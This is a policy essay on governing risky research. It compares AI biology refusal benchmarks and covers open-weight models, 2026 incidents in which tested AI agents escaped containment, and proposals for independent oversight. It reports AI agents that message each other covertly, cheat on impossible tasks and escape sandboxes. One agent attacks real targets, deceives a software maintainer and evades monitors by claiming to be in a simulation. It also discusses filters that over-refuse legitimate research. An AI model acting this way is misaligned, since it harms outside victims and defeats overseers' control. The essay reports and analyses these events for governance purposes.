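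In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware, who helped write the benchmark, described his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration". This is one person's experience, and LatchBio, which also helped produce the benchmark, sells software to biologists. But his account is easy to believe, given how many routine tasks the filters blocked.

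### A benchmark that seems to disagree

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), who work with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reached a more positive conclusion about ordinary questions. They tested 52 models on 542 expert-written questions. Of these, 398 covered dangerous or dual-use subjects that models should refuse to discuss with the general public, and 144 were harmless and should be answered.

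Most of the models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The lowest-scoring model answered 76.3%, which SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives as 75%. The models varied much more on the dangerous questions, refusing from 5.6% to 96.4% of them.

One benchmark found that AI systems often refuse legitimate biology, and the other found that they rarely do. They probably disagree mostly because they count different things as legitimate. BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, though some touch on risky subjects. BioSecBench-Refusal's routine tasks are practical research with some potential for misuse, and Wintermute and colleagues say that they are not "perfectly safe".

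BioTIER might even classify some of those routine tasks as dangerous. One of its categories has 149 questions that models should answer for verified scientists but not for the public. These questions are about dual-use research, including general methods for engineering viruses. If a model refused to help an anonymous user with such a method, BioTIER would count the refusal as a success, while BioSecBench-Refusal could count it as an obstacle to legitimate research.

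The form of the test also matters. Marshall and colleagues asked single questions and gave the models no tools. Wintermute and colleagues gave the models files to analyse in several steps, and a refusal at any step can ruin the whole task. If a filter had an independent 3% chance of blocking each step, it would block about 46% of 20-step tasks. A system could therefore be helpful in conversation and still often fail at long research tasks.

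The two benchmarks also covered different models. BioTIER included many older, smaller and open-weight models that refuse very little, so over-refusal looks rarer in its results. For the models tested in both, the results are broadly similar. Anthropic's models are among the strictest with dangerous requests and also refuse legitimate requests most often.

A third benchmark shows how little the companies agree. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same research questions, and the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model with a high refusal rate isn't necessarily careful, because it could be refusing the wrong requests.

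### Whether fewer mistakes are possible

Companies often have to give up some helpfulness to make a model refuse more. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, reports an example in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). One stage of Beam's safety training increased refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% but reduced answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage reversed most of both changes. These figures cover all kinds of harm, including biology.

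But the trade-off can change. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its refusals of dangerous questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while it answered harmless ones about as often as before. Google had apparently added a filter that blocked more of the requests this benchmark defines as dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become less likely to refuse dangerous questions, with its rate falling from 67.2% to 52.3%. These changes took only weeks, so scientists who rely on an AI system can't be sure it will still help next month, and regulators can't rely on old tests.

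Better scores can also depend on a value judgment that isn't obvious from the number. LatchBio later found that the version of Grok 4.6 then in service had the best result it had seen on BioSecBench-Refusal. The score was a weighted sum of hidden hazards refused and routine tasks completed, so someone who cared more about one than the other could choose different weights and rank the models differently.

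Marshall and colleagues would handle the difficult middle category by checking who the user is. They would keep the most dangerous information out of training data and refuse it to everyone except researchers who test the safeguards. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get dual-use information, and everyone could get the rest. This is better than one rule for all users because the antivenom developer and the anonymous stranger can get different answers. But scientists could share their passwords, and impostors could fake credentials. Requiring institutional oversight also excludes many of the people NTI's checks exclude.

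### What the limits prevent

The benefit of restricting access depends on how much AI helps someone who wants to do harm. The best experiment on novices found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to virology with either AI or only the internet.

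Only 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five). Marshall and colleagues point out that with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The AI group tended to get further on the intermediate steps, though. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so AI could have lowered the chance of success, left it unchanged or more than doubled it.

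The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the stronger models released since, and it didn't test trained scientists. AI might be more useful to an expert than to someone who can't yet grow cells, because the expert already has the practical skills and may need only an answer to one hard question.

Anthropic's recent cases involve people more like that expert. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The users got around Anthropic's regional block and disguised the purpose of their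 work, and Anthropic banned their accounts. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that some of the work may have been gain-of-function research.

It is unclear whether any of the scientists wanted a weapon. In May, one asked Claude for help with a grant application to experiment on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, countries and pathogens partly because it was unsure of their aims. Grant applications are a normal part of research, though a state weapons programme could use them too.

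Outsiders can't check these cases. The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. The complaint is partly fair, because a company that sells safety as a feature benefits from stories about blocked attackers. Anthropic could let an independent expert see the evidence without publishing anything dangerous.

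If Anthropic's account is right, the regional block failed and monitoring caught the users later. That supports NTI's preference for online access, because a company can monitor only the models it runs itself. The account doesn't show that the bans stopped the research, since the scientists could have continued with another company's model or without one.

### Open-weight models

An attacker whom one model refuses can most easily turn to an open-weight model that refuses little. The most permissive model in the BioTIER study answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, or 95%. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388. The strictest model's refusals therefore deny an attacker very little if a permissive model can provide the same information.

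That condition may not hold. BioTIER recorded whether a model gave a substantive answer but not whether the answer was correct. A weaker model might give a confident but useless reply to the question an expert most needs help with. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. *Five Things* notes that this estimate uses a generous definition of catching up, and that companies keep some of their most capable models private, so the real gap is probably longer. If the gap is four months, a company that blocks dangerous answers keeps a new ability from the public for about that long. A four-month delay is small compared with the harm of blocking antivenom research indefinitely, but it could be valuable if defenders used it to prepare.

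Open-weight models have also become stricter. In the BioTIER study, the strictest open-weight model refused 47.1% of the dangerous questions. By November, Beam refused 64.6% in Reflection AI's own test, which placed it second among 13 open-weight models. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the company used different AI graders than the BioTIER study did. More importantly, someone can remove an open-weight model's refusals by training it further.

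Reflection AI argues that releasing Beam adds no material risk, because comparable open-weight models are already available. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but it doesn't limit how much risk can build up over many. If each new model were 5% more useful to an attacker than the one before, every developer could call its own contribution small, yet after 15 releases the usefulness would have doubled. A fixed limit would avoid this problem. For instance, a developer could agree not to release the weights of any model that would help a trained scientist make a dangerous pathogen she couldn't otherwise make. Someone would have to test each model for that ability first.

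## Is testing AI for dangerous abilities itself dangerous research?

To learn whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a bank, a tester has to get the model to try, which AI researchers call elicitation. Testers want to see the model at its most capable, because a company that underestimates a model will give it weak safeguards. They therefore often switch off the filters that ordinary users face. Tests with the filters on would mostly measure the filters, which an attacker may find a way around.

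Some people compare testing AI for dangerous abilities to gain-of-function research, in which scientists produce a hazard in order to study it, but the comparison fits only some AI experiments and is misleading for most tests. A virologist who makes bird flu spread between ferrets has created a danger that might not otherwise exist. A tester who removes a model's filters has usually created no new ability, and the model would be just as capable if the test were cancelled. The main question is then whether the tester can contain the model, as it would be for a laboratory taking a known pathogen out of the freezer.

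One of Anthropic's experiments comes much closer to gain-of-function research, because the researchers gave a model a dangerous tendency in order to learn where such tendencies come from. In August 2026 Anthropic described deliberately training a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other computers. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as bad. The researchers contained the experiment well, because a second AI model simulated the result of every action, so the trained model never acted on a real computer.

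Ordinary training can have a similar effect by accident. OpenAI found that its agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one training run, and that it had sometimes rewarded them for this. So the comparison with gain-of-function research fits training better than it fits testing.

### Three failures of containment

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that models had attacked real targets during hacking exercises. All three had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests.

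| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to contain the models | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests | AISI |
| Whether the models were allowed online | No, but they got around the controls | No, but a mistake left the connection open | Yes |
| Whom they attacked | Hugging Face, other outside services and OpenAI itself | Three organisations, and more in an incident found later | Real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs |
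| What stopped | The evaluation and some training | All cyber evaluations, on 23 July | All the runs, within an hour of the alert |
| What had resumed | Some research work, by 26 August | Internal and external cyber evaluations, by 31 August | Tests in simulations, by 28 September |

OpenAI's failure was the most serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents kept looking for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

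OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Some staff noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents caused an outage. The security team repaired the damage without realising what the agents had been doing, the tests resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

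OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't run them on this evaluation. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that, in the same test, the ordinary ChatGPT setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's protections for outsiders affected by its research were therefore much weaker than those for its customers.

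Anthropic's failure was simpler. Its instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. This resembles the American laboratory accidents in which staff sent out live anthrax they thought was dead. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its records only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

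Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest of these incidents went undetected for about three months, and doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The true delay was longer, because in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic had usually checked only a sample of its test records, which is a poor way to find rare incidents. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the records, they would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six (1 − 0.99^6). Even a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

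In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything was a simulation. It later withdrew much of that defence. When researchers replayed parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model, Mythos 5, behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. The open connection allowed the models to reach real targets, but a well-behaved model would have stopped sooner.

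AISI gave the models it was testing internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, so they didn't have to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity started on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, through general security monitoring, because it had not built a monitor for the test itself. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider.

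### How software differs from a virus

AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. In the AISI and Anthropic cases, switching off the models ended the attacks because the models had never copied themselves to other computers. An escaped virus can't be stopped this way, since it keeps spreading after the laboratory has closed.

Switching a model off doesn't undo what it has done, though. Mythos 5 published a malicious program that ran on 15 outside systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later. A stolen model can also be harder to recover than a stolen virus, because the thief can copy the model's parameters perfectly and almost instantly.

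Isolation is also cheaper for software, at least in principle, because a computer with no outside connection costs far less than an airtight laboratory. But testers want realistic conditions, and models often need to download tools. AISI allowed internet access for this reason, and OpenAI's agents got out through an internal service meant for such downloads. Unlike a pathogen, a capable agent may also search its container for weak points. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve this.

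The obvious alternative is to simulate the whole outside world, as Anthropic did with its deliberately misaligned model. But a simulation may not predict what a model would do in the real world, just as ferrets may not predict how flu behaves in humans. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the misaligned model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody knows how often the newer models would do it on the real internet.

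The evidence so far favors supervising this research over banning it. The three incidents did limited damage, and fairly simple precautions would probably have prevented or shortened each of them. A ban on testing would also leave companies using and selling models whose abilities nobody had measured. The case for a ban would be much stronger if a model could do catastrophic harm before anyone noticed, or copy itself somewhere its developer couldn't reach.

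Anthropic has since written conditions for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and says it follows them itself. Tests should run without internet access by default. Before starting, the testers should have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision, and check that each task can be solved. They must tell the model which targets are off limits, and a monitor must watch each run and stop it if the model goes beyond those limits.

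These conditions address most of what went wrong, but monitors can fail as well. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the old records, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. The ones that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Anthropic asks its partners to commit to the conditions, but no inspector checks that they comply, as one would under the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

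### Rules that keep testers out

Restrictions can also stop outsiders from finding faults that a company has missed or would prefer not to publicise. AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid people to seek harmful output or get around safeguards, which anyone testing those safeguards has to attempt. The company can close the tester's account, and it might also sue for breach of contract or claim that the tester broke a computer-crime law. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it was written for security flaws rather than harmful or biased answers.

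Even rare lawsuits can deter people. If a graduate student thinks testing carries a 1% chance of a $300,000 legal bill, her expected cost is $3,000, and she may earn nothing for reporting a flaw. A large company can easily bear that risk, so it mostly deters people with the least money.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to make two promises in advance. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't close their accounts for this testing. To keep companies from favouring friendly researchers, independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies.

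One objection is that attackers would pose as testers. This is a weak argument against the legal promise, which covers only good-faith conduct and would still let a company sue anyone who used a flaw to do harm. It is a stronger argument against the technical promise, because an impostor would value an account that the company has agreed not to close. Some identity check is therefore reasonable, as it is for managed access to biological models.

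*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) extended the proposal. It called for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to pass reports to every company affected. A trick that defeats one model often works on others, so a tester who tells only one developer may leave the rest exposed.

A safe harbour doesn't help researchers when a model's safeguards block their requests. TechCrunch reported in July 2026 on security researchers who had been blocked by AI safeguards. Anthropic's public models, for example, have filters to stop them from writing malware or code that exploits security flaws. A defender may need such code to find out whether a flaw in her own system is serious, and the filter can't easily distinguish her request from an attacker's. Anthropic reduces these safeguards for evaluators and some early partners,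 but everyone else has to use the filtered version or another company's model.

The AISI incident is a good reason to be careful about this kind of access, since AISI is a government institute with expert staff and its tests still went wrong. It justifies requiring containment and monitoring, which a small team can also provide if someone pays for them, but it doesn't justify reserving access for organisations the company already knows.

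### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument is sound, because testing only final versions before release misses models that are never released.

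METR's earlier work for OpenAI shows what the pledges need to improve on. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had to sign a confidentiality agreement and have OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve its public account. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which left out the earlier incidents during training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

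The investigators still learned a lot. They had records from about 1,300 agents, but these were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also stated that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. More worryingly, they wrote that some of their decisions about drafting and redaction were affected by the concern that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is admirable, but investigators with a legal right of access wouldn't have to depend on invitations.

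Access has improved since then, more clearly at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents under a separate agreement, which lets it see records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

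OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He points out that OpenAI didn't mention that pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is less demanding. He hopes this first phase will lead to the access Altman promised.

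Independence is harder to judge. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on this one contract, but a critical report could still hurt its partnership with Anthropic. Nonprofits that use their own money avoid that conflict, but they are few and small.

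The right to publish has caused the most argument. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. But as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the Reuters article, reports that the companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major cuts.

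Anthropic's distinction is backwards if the aim is to inform the public, because an evaluator with no history with the company is most likely to notice what familiar evaluators have stopped questioning. OpenAI's rule is better because readers at least learn that something is missing, but they can't tell whether it was left out to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but staff who believe the two former employees will be more guarded with evaluators, whatever the contracts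 allow.

Even a free and well-informed evaluator may not change what a company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if the company gives findings little weight in its decisions. Neither pledge gives an evaluator the power to stop a test or a training run. METR has separately asked companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder.

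### Whom the barriers protect

Containment rules mainly protect the public. Isolation and live monitoring would have spared Hugging Face and the software maintainer, who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Because these rules cost the company money and slow its research, it shouldn't be left to enforce them alone.

Filters on public models protect both the public and the company. They make attacks harder for people with no better tool, but they also hinder defenders. This trade-off gets worse as unfiltered models catch up, because attackers can switch to them. Giving vetted defenders access without the filters would keep most of the benefit.

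Contract terms that forbid good-faith testing mostly protect the company. They may deter a careful academic, but they won't stop a criminal who is willing to break into a hospital's network. A company could drop the threat of lawsuits against good-faith testers and still keep all its filters on.

Confidentiality clauses are difficult to judge because the same clause can hide a working method of attack or a record of ignored warnings. OpenAI limited how many excerpts of its agents' raw reasoning the METR and Redwood investigators could print, citing intellectual property rather than public safety. That may be a legitimate business interest, but the company shouldn't be the only judge of it. An outside reviewer with access to the full report could approve cuts that protect dangerous details or real trade secrets, and refuse those that only save the company from embarrassment.

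## Who has the best claim to set the limits?

An AI company shouldn't be the only judge of what it withholds, but most of the other candidates also have a stake in the decision, know too little, or can't enforce it. A good decision-maker understands the research, gains nothing from the decision, has some right to accept risks on other people's behalf, can enforce its limits on everyone who might do the research, and acts in time.

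No candidate does well on all five. The best arrangement is probably for elected lawmakers to hear from the public and then decide how much risk is acceptable and which research needs permission, and for an independent expert body to decide individual cases. Researchers and companies would supply most of the evidence but would not make the final decisions.

The ratings below are rough judgments, based on the cases in this section.

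| Decider | Knowledge | Independence | Legitimacy | Reach | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Institutions | Good on containment | Poor | Poor | Own laboratories | Fair |
| Funders | Good | Poor | Fair, if public | Grantees | Good before work starts |
| Companies | Good | Poor | Poor | Own systems | Good |
| National governments | Fair | Fair | Good | Good where a law exists | Slow to write rules, quick to cut off money |
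| International bodies | Fair | Fair | Fair | Wide but weak | Poor |
| The public | Poor without time to learn | Good | Good | Only through governments | Poor |

### Researchers, institutions, funders and companies

Mirror life is the best case for trusting researchers. Ben Snyder, a biosecurity researcher at Texas A&M University, argues in Think Global Health that policymakers wouldn't have learned of the threat as quickly without the scientists who raised it. But the people who know most about an experiment are often the ones who want to do it. The flu researchers who paused their own work, for example, decided themselves to resume it in 2013. Researchers should be able to warn of a danger, but someone else should decide whether it has passed.

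Universities know their own laboratories well, but they earn money from the research and don't all apply the rules the same way. The Institute for Progress's *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023) criticised differences in how institutions defined risky research. It recommended that NIH check a sample of their reviews and publish anonymised findings from spot audits. Texas A&M's failure to report a laboratory infection in 2006 is another reason for outside checks. Universities should manage containment, but they shouldn't have the final say on how dangerous a project is.

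A funder can act earlier than almost anyone else. NIH could have stopped the bird-flu experiments before the altered viruses existed, but it was also their sponsor. Funding conditions also miss some private work. About 6% of American research on human pathogens is private work with no federal oversight, according to an estimate cited in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025). Funders should enforce limits but not decide whether their own projects fall within them.

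AI companies can act faster still. No legislature could have halted OpenAI's training as quickly as the company did in September 2026, but OpenAI also decided when to resume. A company should always be free to stop, but it should need outside approval to restart the most dangerous work.

### Governments

In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, followed up a complaint about cars parked outside a supposedly empty warehouse. She found nearly a thousand mice and samples of 20 infectious agents, including HIV. Staff from the federal programme that regulates listed pathogens concluded from the labels, without testing any samples, that none was on the list. The CDC then decided that it had no authority to help with testing or the clean-up.

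The business mainly packaged fraudulent test kits and probably did no research. But Snyder and colleagues point out that even if it had been experimenting on dangerous unlisted pathogens, its only federal violation would have been importing samples without a permit. A government has broad authority over research only if its legislature has passed a law that grants it.

Governments can also be slow. The US health department took more than a decade to update its guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Governments move faster when they only have to withhold funding, as the White House did in 2014.

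Elected governments still have the strongest claim to set the limits, because voters can remove them and courts can enforce their laws. They aren't neutral, though. A government that sees AI as a race with China has a reason to tolerate risks that its citizens might reject.

### International bodies

Pandemics cross borders, so an international body would be the natural choice to set the limits if it had any power. In September 2022 the WHO published a global framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It covers laboratory accidents, the security of dangerous materials, and dual-use research. It sets out shared principles and gives governments, funders, institutions and publishers tools and checklists, which each country can adapt.

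The framework is advice, and the WHO can't inspect a laboratory without permission or punish one that ignores the advice. Snyder and colleagues report that the number of high-containment laboratories planned or operating worldwide has nearly doubled since 2010, while outsiders rarely certify that laboratories follow international standards. The framework is most useful to a country that wants good rules but lacks the experts to write them.

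The Biological Weapons Convention is binding, but it has no inspectors. Since 1975 it has prohibited its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents that have no peaceful justification. It doesn't forbid dangerous experiments done for a peaceful purpose, so the bird-flu scientists could do their experiments without their governments breaking the convention.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Members are now supposed to exchange annual reports, but many don't submit any, and nobody is responsible for checking them. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

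In April 2025 the US State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea were violating the convention. Other countries have to judge that claim without an inspector's report. Verification would be difficult even with inspectors, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment. The draft treaty on superintelligence would have inspectors and a technical body, but the American and Chinese governments could each veto its decisions.

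International bodies are therefore better placed to spread standards than to set limits on unwilling countries.

### The public

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments with recombinant DNA. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings, and the city council asked for a three-month halt, which it later extended. The city then appointed eight residents, none of them molecular biologists, to review the research. They included a structural engineer, a former mayor who sold heating oil, and a nun who worked as a nurse.

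The board met for about 100 hours and questioned scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with more safeguards than NIH required. The council wrote most of the board's recommendations into law the next month. The ordinance applied to everyone in the city, including companies that NIH's guidelines didn't bind, and it banned experiments that needed the strictest containment.

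The Cambridge case is good evidence that lay people can handle a technical question if they have enough time. Many scientists had feared a panicked ban, but the residents distinguished between risks and allowed most of the work. The city later became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology. The rules didn't drive the industry away, though Harvard and MIT probably did far more than the rules to attract it.

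The case also shows that a city can restrict research only within its borders. In 1978 a Harvard group led by Walter Gilbert needed the strictest containment to try to clone the human insulin gene, so it took the work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. The eight residents were also chosen by the city, so they were not a random sample of the people who would bear the risk.

Citizens' juries repeat the Cambridge method on a small scale. In September 2022, a jury of 21 people spent four days near Cambridge, England, discussing whether the British government should ever consider changing the law to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. A majority thought it should in some circumstances. All the jurors had personal experience of genetic conditions, so their verdict represents the views of informed patients and relatives rather than the whole country.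 In 2023, a group of 11 members of the public followed the events around Britain's AI safety summit and asked for citizens to have a say in governing AI.

Polls reach far more people, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 2,537 American adults about editing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of a serious disease later in life. About 60% called this an appropriate use of medical technology. But when asked about editing that would require testing on human embryos, 65% said it would take technology too far. In 2021 Pew asked 10,260 adults whether widespread use of gene editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease would be good or bad for society. 30% said good, 30% said bad, and 39% weren't sure.

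AI polls have the same problem. In 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Of those asked, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But the question combined safety with data security, so someone worried only about their medical records would have given the same answer as someone worried about extinction. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban, commissioned the poll of 2,000 adults in which 64% wanted to wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe.

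These results support having some rules, but they can't show whether a particular virus study or training run should go ahead. The public has the best claim to decide how much risk it will accept for what benefit. A jury that hears evidence for several days is a better way than a poll to find out what the public would accept.

### Proposals for an independent authority

If the people who understand the research usually want to do it, one remedy is to hire some of them solely to judge it. In a January 2025 paper from Texas A&M's Scowcroft Institute, Snyder and colleagues propose a new federal agency that would report to the president and would neither fund nor conduct biological research.

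This authority would write one set of regulations for all high-risk research, regardless of who funds the work. Its own panel would review all work that might create a pandemic pathogen. Universities would still review most other dual-use research, and the authority would overrule them only in extreme circumstances. It would also take over the programme for listed agents, register laboratories, and monitor purchases of items with few uses outside pathogen research, such as the protective suits that the strictest laboratories need. Applying the rules to private research would probably require an act of Congress.

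The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would cover only federal funding. A nine-member board would vote on each high-risk project within 120 days, and no agency could fund such a project without the board's approval. The members would be an executive director with a scientific background, five other scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. They would have to consider whether safer research could provide the same benefit, but no single factor would decide the outcome. The board would also set the minimum safeguards for each project.

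Richard Ebright, a chemist who supports the bill, said in 2024 that its definitions covered less than 0.1% of biomedical research. That is his own figure, reported in *Historic Biosafety Law Advances with Strong Bipartisan Support!* by Biosafety Now, which campaigned for the bill. Jay Bhattacharya, who now runs NIH, also endorsed the bill then, because he thought the people who pay for research should have a say in its risks.

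Herrin reported in *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* that the Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill's current version 11 to 2 in July 2025. It went to the full Senate that September, and Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) showed no further action as of June 2026. The House version hadn't advanced since it was introduced in March 2025. Both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

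One president could choose the whole board, because the president would appoint all nine members and their four-year terms would start at about the same time. The bill lets the president remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. That may not protect them much, since in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of other boards with similar protection while their lawsuits continued.

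Congress could also put pressure on the board. The Senate committee that would oversee the board could see all its records. In August 2026, that committee voted 8 to 7 along party lines to hold Anthony Fauci in contempt, according to CNN's *Republican-led Senate panel will ask Justice Department to charge Dr. Anthony Fauci* (2026). Fauci, who used to run NIH's infectious-disease institute, had refused to answer questions about the pandemic. Some good candidates for the board might not want to answer to that committee.

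This objection is strong, but it also applies to the present system. The president's order led to the suspension of 40 projects in 2025 with no board involved. Staggered terms and published reasons for each decision would reduce the danger but not remove it.

The board could slow research. A high-risk project couldn't go ahead without the board's approval, even if the board missed its 120-day deadline. But an agency could temporarily fund emergency research if the board hadn't decided within 15 days. More worryingly, agencies would have to notify the board 30 days before funding any life sciences research, which would mean many thousands of notices a year. The bill authorises $30 million a year for the board. Congress could shorten the delays by requiring notices only for work with pathogens.

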